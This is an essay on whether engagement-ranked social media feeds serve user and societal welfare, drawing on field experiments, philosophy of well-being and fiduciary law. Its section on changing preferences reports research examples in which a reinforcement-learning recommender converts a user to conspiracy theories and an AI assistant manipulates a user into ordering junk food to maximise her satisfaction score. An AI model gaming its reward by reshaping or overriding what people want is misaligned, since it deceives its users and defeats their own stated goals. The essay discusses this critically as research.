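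The size of the effect is much less certain than the reasoning behind it. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join the study, and those who refused liked the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 57% of those willing to take part said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 39% of those who refused. The collective deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but the survey company had signed up about 7% of undergraduates at the colleges in the sample. Students still put the chance of a collective Instagram deactivation at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely gave more negative valuations.

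Students might also have been expressing a general dislike of technology companies. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on navigation apps such as Google Maps, and people valued those highly even when everyone would lose them. This makes it unlikely that the wording of the questions produced the result. But people rarely use navigation apps to pass the time, so the comparison is a weak test of whether students simply disapprove of how their classmates spend their time.

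The middle row of the table is also odd. Students wanted $39 to give up TikTok when most of the other participants had supposedly left. They seem to value it quite highly when few classmates use it, but wish it didn't exist when many do. The researchers connect this to evidence that people enjoy having what others lack.

People without accounts may lose out too. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports that people without accounts would pay an average of $67 to have others leave TikTok and $39 to have them leave Instagram. The Instagram figure deserves little weight because the later version has only 25 participants who were not active on Instagram.

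### What ranking by engagement adds

People could overuse a platform, or feel trapped on it, even if it showed posts chronologically, so to find out what ranking contributes, researchers need to compare what the same user sees under different rankings. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this for Twitter in February 2023. In their study, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-based feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, to form a chronological feed. Each person then answered questions about all these tweets in a random order.

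| Outcome | Engagement-based feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger (political tweets only) | +0.75 |
| Author expresses hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
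| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

The engagement-based feed was clearly angrier and more hostile than the chronological one. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. But people only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and they preferred the chronological feed's tweets only for politics.

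Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from each person's twenty or so tweets, choosing the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed had less anger and hostility and more happiness than the engagement-based one. However, almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed also had fewer tweets from political opponents. People's opinions of their opponents were no better after reading it than after reading the engagement-based feed.

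When several tweets had the same rating, ranking the non-hostile ones first, instead of ordering them at random, greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. Northwestern (2026) reports a trial in which re-ranking also cut people's exposure to toxic posts and preserved their enjoyment.

These results have several limitations. The third feed could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement, whereas a real platform has thousands. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. A chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, because the ranking influences whom people follow and what authors write. The study recorded people's reactions straight after each tweet, and it is less clear that these reactions last. A trial on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the platforms'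 ranking on hostility between parties, but *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that seven weeks of an algorithmic feed made people's opinions more conservative.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is a newer audit that compares feeds with people's values instead of their ratings. In the autumn of 2024, 715 American users completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. A language model then identified the values that posts expressed. Users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship, but −0.15 with the values that the "For You" feed made more prominent. The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and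 a repeat of the study found a slight positive correlation for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are to blame. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards posts that didn't, as if they were often arguing. Twitter's published weights were much higher for replies than for likes, so the system may have learned from these arguments to show people more to argue with. The evidence for this is thin, because only 6.8% of the 961 likes, reposts and replies recorded were replies, or about 65. The researchers say a proper test would have to establish cause and effect.

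Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) goes further than the study by saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The data on likes and reposts suggest the opposite. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, says more carefully in the same article that people engage "sometimes because we agree with it, and sometimes because we're angry at it," and that platforms treat both as a wish for more.

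A mismatch with someone's values also doesn't prove that they dislike the feed. A person who cares about nature may well want to read about a politician opening a coal mine. When Milli and colleagues asked users directly, they rated the engagement-based feed slightly higher. But in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values their feed should favour, and the resulting order had no correlation with the engagement ranking. Ranking by engagement seems to leave out at least something that people would ask for if they could.

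X has also replaced its ranking model since both audits, and the new weights favour replies over likes less heavily.

### Evidence that personalised ranking helps

Recommender systems can also benefit people, so the evidence above does not show that they leave people worse off in general. Uğurel and Yabe describe a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues (2024) estimated the consumer surplus from personalised rankings. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* gives the setting as Wayfair, an online furniture shop. Shoppers gained substantially from personalised rankings compared with a single list of bestsellers, although the gains were uneven.

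Consumer surplus is a much better guide to welfare here than it is for TikTok. People pay money for a sofa and usually think about it first, and they rarely buy one because they fear being the only person without it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that predicting people's tastes from their behaviour can help them. It provides little evidence on whether a social media feed should maximise engagement, because it compares personalisation with bestsellers rather than comparing different objectives for personalisation.

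The Netflix study, most of whose authors work for the company, has the same limitation. It used data on two million American users and about 7,000 titles to estimate how much people would watch under other recommender systems. Engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix used its method from ten years earlier, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random.

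In the same study, people were more likely to watch a title when Netflix recommended it to them than an average user was without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference arose because Netflix recommended titles to people who were likelier to watch them anyway. Another 42% arose because those people responded more strongly to the recommendation than others would have, and only 7% was the boost that a recommendation would give with any user.

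This makes it less likely that people watch Netflix's suggestions merely because they are at the top of the screen, but it doesn't show whether the suggestions are good for them. If some people find true crime hard to resist, recommending it to exactly those people will also get a strong response.

The Netflix paper notes that engagement and variety in viewing correlate strongly with long-term satisfaction and with whether people keep subscribing. But it treats these as evidence of value to the company, and "refrain[s] from making precise claims about the user value of personalized recommendations" because the same increase in viewing could have different causes, with different consequences for users. In one respect, welfare is easier to study on Netflix than on a free feed, because Netflix users have to decide whether the service is still worth paying for.

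### Addictive design and well-being

The evidence is also uneven on addictive design, meaning features said to produce compulsive use, such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, reviewed the subject in *Addictive online design* (November 2026). The summary states as fact that the business model encourages companies to design for maximum engagement and that psychological mechanisms make the common features effective. It is more cautious about the consequences, saying that problematic use "might result" and calling the risks to well-being "potential". According to the summary, the review also covers gaps and points of debate.

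The experiments above support that difference in confidence. Payments and time limits revealed habits and self-control problems in how people use these apps, whereas weeks away from Facebook improved people's mood only a little. None of the experiments switched off autoplay or infinite scroll on its own, so a designer cannot use them to work out how much either feature contributes.

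## Deciding what counts as welfare, and whose

The studies of real users relied on different ideas of what makes people better off. The screen-time experiment compared people's use with what they would have chosen in advance, the Facebook trial measured mood, and the Twitter audit recorded which tweets people said they wanted to see. Someone can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so anyone who sets a recommender system's objective has to choose between them. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that most research on recommender systems never makes this choice properly, because researchers treat the satisfaction of preferences as the measure of welfare without a coherent account of how preferences, choices and welfare are related.

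The choice matters in ordinary cases. Suppose a user called Maya gets into bed at eleven, watches comedy clips until one, and enjoys nearly all of them. At seven she is tired and wishes she had gone to sleep earlier, but she does the same thing most nights.

### Three accounts of well-being

Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. For a hedonist, a person's life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham measured both by their intensity and duration.

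A hedonist's feed would therefore maximise pleasure minus pain over Maya's whole life, including the hours when she isn't using it. Suppose the clips give her 3 units of pleasure an hour for two hours, tiredness takes away half a unit an hour for the next eight, and regret takes away another half a unit in total. She gains 6 − 4 − 0.5 = 1.5 units, so the feed should keep showing her clips. If tiredness takes away a full unit an hour, she loses 2.5 units, and the feed should stop so that she can sleep. The platform has a detailed record of the two hours she spends watching, but it has no record of the eight hours when she is tired.

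The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives without their knowing that they were plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake because people want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from life if they care about things other than pleasure, which would explain why the machine repels us even if hedonism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a mistake to dismiss hedonism quickly because of this one example.

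On a desire theory, Maya's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The simplest version counts whatever she wants now, and at half past midnight she wants another clip. A version that adds up satisfied desires over a lifetime is little better. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but makes people want it badly every morning and suffer if they don't get it. Someone who takes it satisfies a strong desire every day, yet nobody has a reason to start. A feed that makes Maya want the next clip and then plays it is similar, although she enjoys the clips. If she watches sixty, she satisfies sixty small desires and frustrates one, her desire to be asleep by midnight.

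Desire theorists can avoid this result by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole. Many also require that the desires be informed. The encyclopedia's example is an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk rather than become a cook or a gardener, without knowing what the other two lives are like. A user who has only ever seen comedy clips is in a similar position when a feed offers her astronomy.

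Under an informed-desire theory, the feed should give Maya what she would want if she knew all the facts, including how she will feel at seven. This still limits what designers can choose for her. In the encyclopedia's version, people benefit only from getting things they actually want, so filling Maya's feed with astronomy lectures she doesn't want wouldn't benefit her, even if she would want them with better information. And if she knows exactly what she loses by watching the clips and still prefers to watch them, then on this theory watching them is best for her.

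Objective list theorists think that some things are good for people whatever their attitude to them. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, gives health, knowledge, autonomy, achievement, friendship and aesthetic experience as examples. He proposes that something belongs on the list if it meets five conditions:

- Most people want it most of the time.
- Most people who have it welcome it, even if they did not want it before.
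- The satisfaction it gives lasts.
- People who have it without noticing can come to appreciate it.
- People miss it badly when they lose it.

Sleep, as a part of health, does well on this test because people hardly ever celebrate a normal night's sleep but miss it badly when they can't get one. Comedy clips do worse because the satisfaction they give fades quickly. For the same reason, Reichlin even doubts that pleasure as such belongs on the list. A feed built on his view would favour whatever helped Maya to rest, learn or see her friends. The clips would count only so far as they served one of these goods, perhaps by giving her something to send to a friend.

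Critics call such theories elitist because they imply that things can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Some philosophers therefore hold that the items on the list benefit only people who enjoy or want them. This view would suit a recommender system quite well, since people don't benefit from a feed of worthy content that they don't want to open.

Designers can remove the worst content without settling this debate. A headline that disappoints everyone who clicks on it gives no pleasure, satisfies no informed desire and adds nothing to anyone's knowledge. But the accounts can lead to different conclusions about Maya, and there are probably a great many people like her.

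### What users endorse on reflection

Maya wants to watch another clip but wishes she didn't want to. Harry Frankfurt made this kind of conflict famous in a 1971 essay, and Pomona College lecture notes explain his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch a clip. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for a certain first-order desire to move one to act. Someone can have a second-order desire without the corresponding volition. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who wants to feel a craving for drugs, in order to understand his patients, but doesn't want to take any.

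Frankfurt contrasts two drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, so he takes it against his will. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", never considers which of his desires he should act on. Maya at one in the morning is a very mild case of the unwilling addict.

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, applies this to social media. He argues that people are more authentically themselves when they act on desires they endorse, and that current feeds get in the way because they learn from behaviour. On this view, a feed should aim at what its users endorse on reflection. Frankfurt's account gives a reason for the two-selves model's unargued assumption that the reflective self's interests are the user's welfare, because on that account the desires Maya endorses are more fully her own.

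Behaviour alone can't show which desires those are. Brown imagines spending twelve seconds on a video. He may have liked it and want more, or it may have caught his eye although he has no preference for such videos. He may think they are a waste of time and prefer something else. He may have hated it, or he may not have been watching because his spouse was talking to him. A platform that recorded only the twelve seconds would treat all these cases alike.

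Asking people whether they regret watching something helps, but their answers can be misread. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure, and someone who dislikes exercise and dislikes that about themselves has a "guilty hatred". Ashton and Franklin point out that people with a guilty pleasure do not necessarily want to lose it. A viewer might be embarrassed by her taste in comedy but happy to keep it. To find out whether she wants to stop watching, a platform would have to ask her that, not just whether she feels bad.

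The reflective view probably doesn't always deserve to win, either. The Pomona notes invite students to think of someone who would be freer acting on a first-order desire than on a second-order one. If Maya grew up in a house where all idle pleasure was considered shameful, her regret may come more from her parents than from her own judgement. The notes also raise the question of why one should stop at the second order, since Maya might wish she were less strict with herself about bedtime. Frankfurt (2005) wrote in a later lecture that our habit of standing back to judge our own feelings threatens our well-being by making us less spontaneous. A feed that prompted Maya after every clip to say whether she approved of laughing at it would be unbearable.

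A further problem is that people partly discover what they endorse through what others recommend to them. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters, which she would probably never have asked for. Brown warns that users can also draw false conclusions about themselves, because the system may be recommending things for unrelated reasons, such as the neighbourhood they live in. He would keep the unexpected suggestions and have the platform explain them, for example by telling users that they often engage with posts popular in a certain group and asking whether they want more.

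### When a feed changes what people want

So far, we have assumed that the feed only has to discover Maya's preferences, but watching it every night can also change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of Bob, whose feed can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't believe in conspiracies and values each showing at −100, but the first would convert him, and he would value each later one at +100. Suppose that being left alone is worth 0 to him both before and after he is converted, and that the system has ten chances to show him a conspiracy theory.

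| Whose judgement counts | Value of ten showings | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before he is converted | −1,000 | Leave him alone |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 900 = +800 | Convert him |
| Bob after he is converted | +1,000 | Convert him |

Some recommender systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which series of actions brings the most reward over time. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the reward is engagement, such a system in effect uses the middle row, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. Converting Bob then brings more reward, even if nobody intends it, as long as the system plans more than two steps ahead.

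Designers could instead stick to the preferences Bob had at the start. That protects him if he doesn't already believe the conspiracy theories, but if he does, the system will keep showing them to him for ever. More generally, this approach may keep people from outgrowing their opinions. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts, and find that each either leads to influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

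This is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace engagement with a survey. In another of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse her later requests for junk food. The assistant has been trained to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health and helps her order fast food, and she ends up truly satisfied. Likewise, a company that judged its feed by how few users regret their evenings could improve its score either by helping Maya get to sleep or by showing her weeks of clips that make fun of people who go to bed early.

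*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes that designers estimate before launch how a system would change users' preferences, and penalise it for changes outside a safe range. Ashton and Franklin say the paper's benchmark for natural change is how preferences would shift if users saw random recommendations. They object that some people want their preferences to change, and give the example that one of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. They suggest that a system which could predict its effect on someone's tastes should ask permission first, much as film ratings warn people before they watch. But they admit that the system might also change people's meta-preferences, their preferences about what to prefer, and then get permission for anything.

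Some circumstances make a change in what someone likes easier to trust, though there may be no formula that separates good changes from bad ones. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) asks whether people have meaningful options, understand the relevant consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims. If Maya came to love late-night comedy on a feed she could reset whenever she liked, there would be little to worry about. Her contentment would be much weaker evidence that she was better off if the feed had also stopped showing her anything else.

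### The paternalism objection

Suppose a designer decides that Maya would be better off asleep and makes her feed boring after midnight. Maya could object that she is an adult, she knows when her alarm will go off, and nobody asked the company to manage her bedtime. The designer may well be right about what is good for her, but that doesn't give the designer the right to overrule her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can have a highly elitist view of well-being and still oppose all paternalistic interference. So none of the three accounts of well-being could justify the boring feed by itself.

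One reply is that every ranking already shapes what people choose, because something has to be at the top. A feed that automatically plays the next clip at half past midnight is also influencing Maya. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that ranking by engagement is neutral, but it doesn't show that all ways of shaping choices are equally acceptable. Hiding the clips completely would take away Maya's choice to watch them, while putting a calmer video first, or asking her in the afternoon when she would like the feed to stop, would influence her but leave the choice with her.

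A better reply is that the goals people endorse are their own. If Maya sets a midnight limit on Sunday afternoon, a feed that winds down at midnight is carrying out her decision. She may still change her mind when a friend sends her something or she has the next day off, so she needs a way to override the limit. *Position* (2026), a paper on optimising language models for well-being, takes this approach. It calls for letting users choose how much the system pushes back, see brief reasons when it does, and override it. It acknowledges that some paternalism remains even when people opt in.

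The reply is much weaker when the company infers what Maya would endorse. Since so few users adjust the controls, the company would be guessing for nearly everyone. Brown notes that this evidence comes from the controls platforms offer now, and that people might use a system they could talk to. Until they do, the default setting will determine what most people see. A default based on a guess about their deeper wishes is still somewhat paternalistic, though less so if people know about it and can change it in a few seconds.

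Frankfurt counted young children as wantons, beings without second-order volitions, so a six-year-old may not yet have any for a feed to respect or overrule. Some philosophers also think that children need their own theory of well-being. Someone else has to judge what is good for a small child, and parents have a much better claim to do so than a platform. But a fifteen-year-old usually has strong views about what sort of person to be, and Frankfurt's distinction doesn't settle the age at which those views should become decisive.

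The objection therefore seems strong against a company that overrules informed adults for their own good, but it is weak against one that asks people what they want and helps them achieve it.

### What one person's data cannot show

Even a company that asked Maya everything might misunderstand what her well-being depends on. Docherty and Biega (2022), in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, argue that well-being depends on culture and social conditions, and that platforms are wrong to treat it as a property of individuals that they can read from each person's use. Maya may be up at one in the morning because she works late shifts and has no other time to herself. If the feed got her to go to bed earlier, she would lose her only leisure and still work the same shifts. Docherty and Biega cite a study of excessive video gaming which found that people with high stress and low self-esteem were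 playing to escape, and they question whether reducing use helps such people if the cause remains.

They also test how much a platform could learn from engagement data by asking whether a "yes" to each of the eight questions in a standard internet addiction questionnaire would be visible in its records. Only two probably would: needing more and more time online to feel satisfied, and repeatedly failing to cut down. The rest mostly concern life offline, such as lying to one's family or risking a job. Even the visible patterns are ambiguous, because a user who disappears for two weeks and then returns may have tried to quit and failed, or may have been travelling without a reliable connection.

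A platform could fill these gaps by asking people about their jobs, families and moods, or by trying to infer them. Docherty and Biega don't recommend this, because it would give intimate information to companies that already have a lot of power over their users.

Culture creates a separate problem that more data wouldn't solve. If one user searches for the nearest yoga studio and another for the nearest bar, nobody can say which search is better for well-being without a view of what living well means for each person. Docherty and Biega cite scholars who argue that surveys asking people how satisfied they are with their own lives already contain such a view. In more collectivist traditions, duty to others and social harmony are a large part of living well. A company that designs its survey in California and uses the answers to rank feeds in India may be applying its own culture's idea of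 living well without noticing.

The criticism is a convincing warning against well-being scores for individuals and league tables of countries. It is a weaker objection to randomised experiments, because they spread night workers and people in bad housing about evenly between the old feed and the new one. Researchers still have to decide what to ask people, though, and an average can hide harm to people with hard lives if the feed helps people with easy ones.

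Docherty and Biega's suggestions include reducing specific harms, letting users help decide what "well" means, and not building some products at all. They worry that involving users in that decision could burden them with protecting themselves.

### When the user's gain is somebody else's loss

Suppose Maya's favourite clips are funny and she endorses watching them, but they also spread a false rumour about a restaurant. The owner, who may never have opened the app, loses customers. Economists call such a cost an externality, because it falls on someone who had no part in the choice. Other externalities are spread more widely. A post that makes political opponents look monstrous may please each reader but slightly worsen public debate for everyone, including people without an account.

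A feed that maximised user welfare perfectly, on any of the three accounts, could still do this kind of damage. Designers who want to prevent it need to count societal well-being separately, and the simplest way is to add it to the score:

score = user value + λ × social value

Here λ sets how much the effect on society counts. Suppose item A is worth 5 to the user and −4 to society, while item B is worth 4 to the user and 1 to society.

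| λ | Score of A (5 − 4λ) | Score of B (4 + λ) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.1 | A |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | B |

Choosing B leaves the user worse off by 1 and society better off by 5, so B scores higher once λ is above 1/5. If both values are in the same units, and the social value adds up the effects on everyone else, then a stranger's loss counts as much as the user's at λ = 1 and a fifth as much at λ = 0.2. In practice, social value would probably be on its own scale, such as a rating for hostility, and λ would have to both convert between the scales and express a moral view. As with X's weight on reports, an outsider who saw only the number could not separate the conversion from the moral view.

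The paternalism objection doesn't apply here in the same way, because it concerns people's choices about their own lives, and the restaurant owner's livelihood is not Maya's to give up. But people disagree about what is good for society at least as much as about what is good for themselves. If item A is a furious post about a corrupt mayor, one person may rate its social value at −4 because it is hostile, and another at +2 because it exposes corruption. With a rating of +2, A scores 5 + 2λ and beats B however large λ is. So whoever assigns the social values has as much power over the ranking as whoever sets λ.

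The company can set both, and at present it usually does so by leaving social value out or by choosing penalties in private. Whether it can legitimately do this is part of the larger question of what platforms owe people. Letting each user set λ also has a problem, because those who enjoy hostile posts will choose 0 and other people will be harmed. The same is true of middleware, Brown's example of a service that lets users choose a feed from an outside provider, such as a group of universities. It would give Maya far more say over what is good for her, but it would give the restaurant owner none.

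*Recommending With, Not For* (2025) argues that designers should give up some of their power and let affected communities help decide what counts as a social good, because otherwise organisations may impose a vision those communities don't share. This is the most attractive answer in principle, but it is easiest to carry out for something like a local news service, whose community is fairly easy to identify. A global platform affects billions of people who disagree with one another, and those with time to attend a consultation may not be representative. Governments can claim to speak for non-users as well as users, but a government that set λ for political posts could use it to bury its critics.

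## Whether platforms have a moral duty to design for welfare

A company could know exactly what was good for Maya and for the restaurant owner and still ask why it should act on it. A cinema, for example, has no duty to make sure its customers get to bed early. People who say that platforms have a duty to design for welfare may mean any of three duties, and an argument for the least demanding may not support the most demanding.

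| Duty | How a company could break it | What the duty means for an objective based on engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Not to harm users | It keeps sending late-night notifications after its own tests show that they make teenagers ill | Engagement is acceptable within limits |
| Not to work against users' interests | It learns that Maya can't stop after midnight and saves its most gripping clips for then | Engagement gained at the user's expense is ruled out |
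| To promote the good of users or the public | It never checks whether another ranking would leave people better off | Something else has to replace engagement as the goal |

A company can work against people without harming them much. In the screen-time experiment, unwanted use cost the average person about 20 cents a day. Someone who took 20 cents a day from Maya's purse would be wronging her, even though few would call a loss that small a harm.

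### Harm that a company can foresee

The argument for a duty not to harm users would be familiar to any toy manufacturer:

1. A company must not expose people to serious harm that it can foresee and can prevent at reasonable cost.
2. Ranking by engagement exposes some users to serious harm.
3. Platforms can foresee this harm and can prevent it at reasonable cost.
4. Therefore, platforms must change the rankings that cause it.

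Hardly anyone rejects the first premise, so the dispute is about the facts. *Safe by Default* (Szymielewicz, 2024), a briefing published by the campaign group People vs Big Tech, cites internal research in which Meta attributed 64% of new members of extremist groups to its own recommendations. The figure doesn't show how many would have found such a group anyway, but it suggests that Meta knew its recommendations were leading people to these groups. The briefing also cites Amnesty International's finding that TikTok showed videos glorifying suicide to several 13-year-olds' accounts in less than an hour. This is evidence of a risk rather than an injury, but a toy manufacturer would act on a risk to children before any were injured.

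The small average effects in the experiments on quitting Facebook don't refute the second premise. A feature that seriously harms one user in 10,000 barely changes the average, but on a platform with a billion users it harms 100,000 people. The company would still have to weigh that harm against any good the feature does other users, which is part of what "reasonable cost" means.

The duty also has to cover harms that a company didn't know about but would have found through reasonable testing. If it covered only known harms, a company's safest policy would be never to look for them. Most harms don't show up in a company's logs, but it can run a randomised experiment and ask people how they are. This may reveal harm to a group even when the company can't tell which members are suffering.

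Some harms result from the combined actions of many people. The philosopher Seth Lazar's *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* describes someone trapped in a tank that will fill with water if a switch flips. A thousand people each have a button that may earn them a reward and has a 0.001 chance of flipping the switch. Each can say that pressing their button would almost certainly do no harm, but if they all press, the chance that the person drowns is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Lazar calls this a stochastic harm. In a variation, which illustrates a collective harm, each button adds a litre of water, and the person drowns once the tank holds more than 700 litres.

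Some posts each have a tiny chance of radicalising somebody, and likes under an insult can each add a little to the harm it does. Lazar thinks banning individual users would be out of proportion to what each of them did. He holds the platform responsible for limiting how far such posts spread, because it joins the users' separate actions into something dangerous.

The argument from harm supports limits on engagement that protect the restaurant owner as well as users. But a company could respect every limit and still waste a lot of its users' time.

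### Influence that bypasses a person's reasons

Suppose the system finds that Maya never closes the app after a clip that ends on an unanswered question, and starts showing her those clips at midnight. She may come to no measurable harm. The complaint is about the method:

1. It is wrong to steer people by getting around their ability to decide for reasons.
2. Some feeds steer people in this way, by finding out what triggers their impulses and supplying it.
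3. Therefore, it is wrong to run such feeds, even if nobody comes to harm.

Lazar similarly defines manipulation as using communication to influence people's decisions in ways that compromise their autonomy. It is hard to say which feeds do this. A novelist may end a chapter on a cliffhanger to keep people up, and few readers feel wronged. One test is whether the influence would still work if it were explained. If the app told Maya that it had chosen a clip because she finds it hard to stop at this hour, she might put the phone down. Lazar suspects that targeted advertising would also work less well if people could see clearly how companies had tracked them and predicted their behaviour. But the test isn't perfect, because potato chips are still hard to resist after people read on the packet how the manufacturer made them that way.

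It is also unclear whether manipulation requires intent. A ranking model has no intentions, and in the two-selves model a platform that wants only to please its users can feed their impulses by mistake. Lazar counts unintended influence on whole populations as manipulation, and gives the example of platforms contributing to anxiety about body image. People who reject that definition can still accept much of the argument, because managers decide which changes go live. If managers see evidence that a feature lengthens sessions by appealing to users' impulses, and keep it for that reason, they intend that influence.

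By this argument, manipulating people is wrong even when it benefits them. A designer who used made-up health warnings to frighten Maya into going to bed would also be manipulating her, even if the sleep did her good. So the argument supports part of the duty not to work against users, but it doesn't show that anyone must make users' lives better. It also limits how a company may try to do so.

### Loyalty to people who depend on the platform

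A lawyer who learns from a client that a house is underpriced may not buy it before the client can. The law calls someone with this kind of duty a fiduciary. In 2014 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies that hold people's data similarly, and he developed the idea in an essay on free speech (Balkin, 2015). *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020) quotes his definition of an information fiduciary as a person or business that, because of its relationship with someone, has "taken on special duties with respect to the information they obtain". *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (Balkin, 2020) lists these duties as confidentiality, care and loyalty.

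Loyalty matters most for ranking. Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, work out in detail what it would demand. Applied to feeds, their argument is roughly this:

1. Anyone who invites people's trust, and so gains power over them, must not use that power against them.
2. Platforms invite trust, control what their users see, and hold data that expose their users' weaknesses.
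3. A platform that pursues engagement at its users' expense uses that power against them.
4. Therefore, platforms must not pursue engagement at their users' expense.

One of their examples is a map app that sends a driver on a longer route to please an advertiser. The driver loses only a few minutes, but they shared their location to get home, and the company used it to serve the advertiser.

Loyalty can mean following someone's instructions, as a lawyer does after advising a client, even when the instructions are foolish. It can also mean acting in someone's best interests, as a trustee does by refusing to spend a teenage orphan's inheritance on sports cars. Richards and Hartzog mostly prefer best interests, because few users understand the technology well enough to give useful instructions. For instance, an email service might briefly keep a deleted message in case the user pressed the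 button by mistake. They admit that this approach is somewhat paternalistic, but say that every duty of loyalty is.

The best-interests standard seems to suit deleted emails better than feeds. Hardly anyone has firm views about how long a server should keep a message, but Maya has views about her own bedtime, and a company that replaced them with its own would face the paternalism objection. Richards and Hartzog leave some room for obeying people's instructions when they are clear, and a midnight limit that Maya had set herself would be a very clear instruction.

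They also confine the duty to what people expose to the company. A company that runs a dating app would have to care about its users' choices on the app, the relationships they hope to form there and the data it collects, but it wouldn't have to make sure they brushed their teeth. Since Richards and Hartzog count time and attention among the things people entrust to platforms, a company that runs a video app would have to care about Maya's lost hours, but it would have no duty to improve her diet.

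Their proposal mainly prohibits designing tools or processing data in ways that conflict with users' best interests. Loyalty therefore strongly supports a duty not to work against users, and gives some support to a duty to promote their good within the relationship. It gives much less support to a duty to the public. Loyal lawyers often serve their clients in ways that harm other people. Similarly, a feed that is perfectly loyal to Maya might still show her the funny rumour, because the restaurant owner never trusted the app with anything.

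Hartzog and Richards (2022) argue in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* that loyalty can support collective well-being, in response to the criticism that it is too individualistic. This is plausible where users share an interest, such as not living among misinformed neighbours, but less so where they enjoy something that hurts only outsiders.

### Whether a company that sells attention can be loyal

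Khan and Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), doubt that Balkin's idea can deal with the problems it is meant to solve. In *Symposium*, a short version of the article, they explain why platforms are a poor match for doctors and lawyers. A doctor brings expertise to each patient and needs private information to treat them. Facebook gives people access to a communications network, which it could do without tracking them across the internet. Patients usually know roughly what they are agreeing to, but surveys suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook's users don't know that it collects data to classify their interests and traits.

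These differences weaken the analogy, but they don't excuse Facebook. If it collects private information it doesn't need, without people's knowledge, it has all the more reason not to use that information against them.

Khan and Pozen's main objection to treating platforms as information fiduciaries is that loyalty to users would conflict with the duty directors already owe to shareholders. Facebook's paying customers are advertisers, and Khan and Pozen, as quoted in Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), argue that addictive use, inflammatory posts and weaker privacy norms are all good for its business. A Facebook loyal to its users would reduce all three, and each change would threaten its profits. Its directors would have to either break their duty to shareholders or put shareholders first, and in the second case Khan and Pozen find it "unclear what work the concept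 is supposed to be doing".

Balkin replies that the fiduciary model is fully consistent with managers' duties to shareholders, and also that it would transform existing business models. Tuch shows how these claims could both be true. Under Balkin's proposal, the company would owe loyalty to its users, while its directors would still owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders under the law of Delaware, where the largest platforms are incorporated. That law requires directors to pursue profit by lawful means. If one ranking would earn $10 million but break the company's legal duty to users, and another would earn $7 million and respect that duty, the directors' duty to shareholders doesn't require or even allow them to choose the first.

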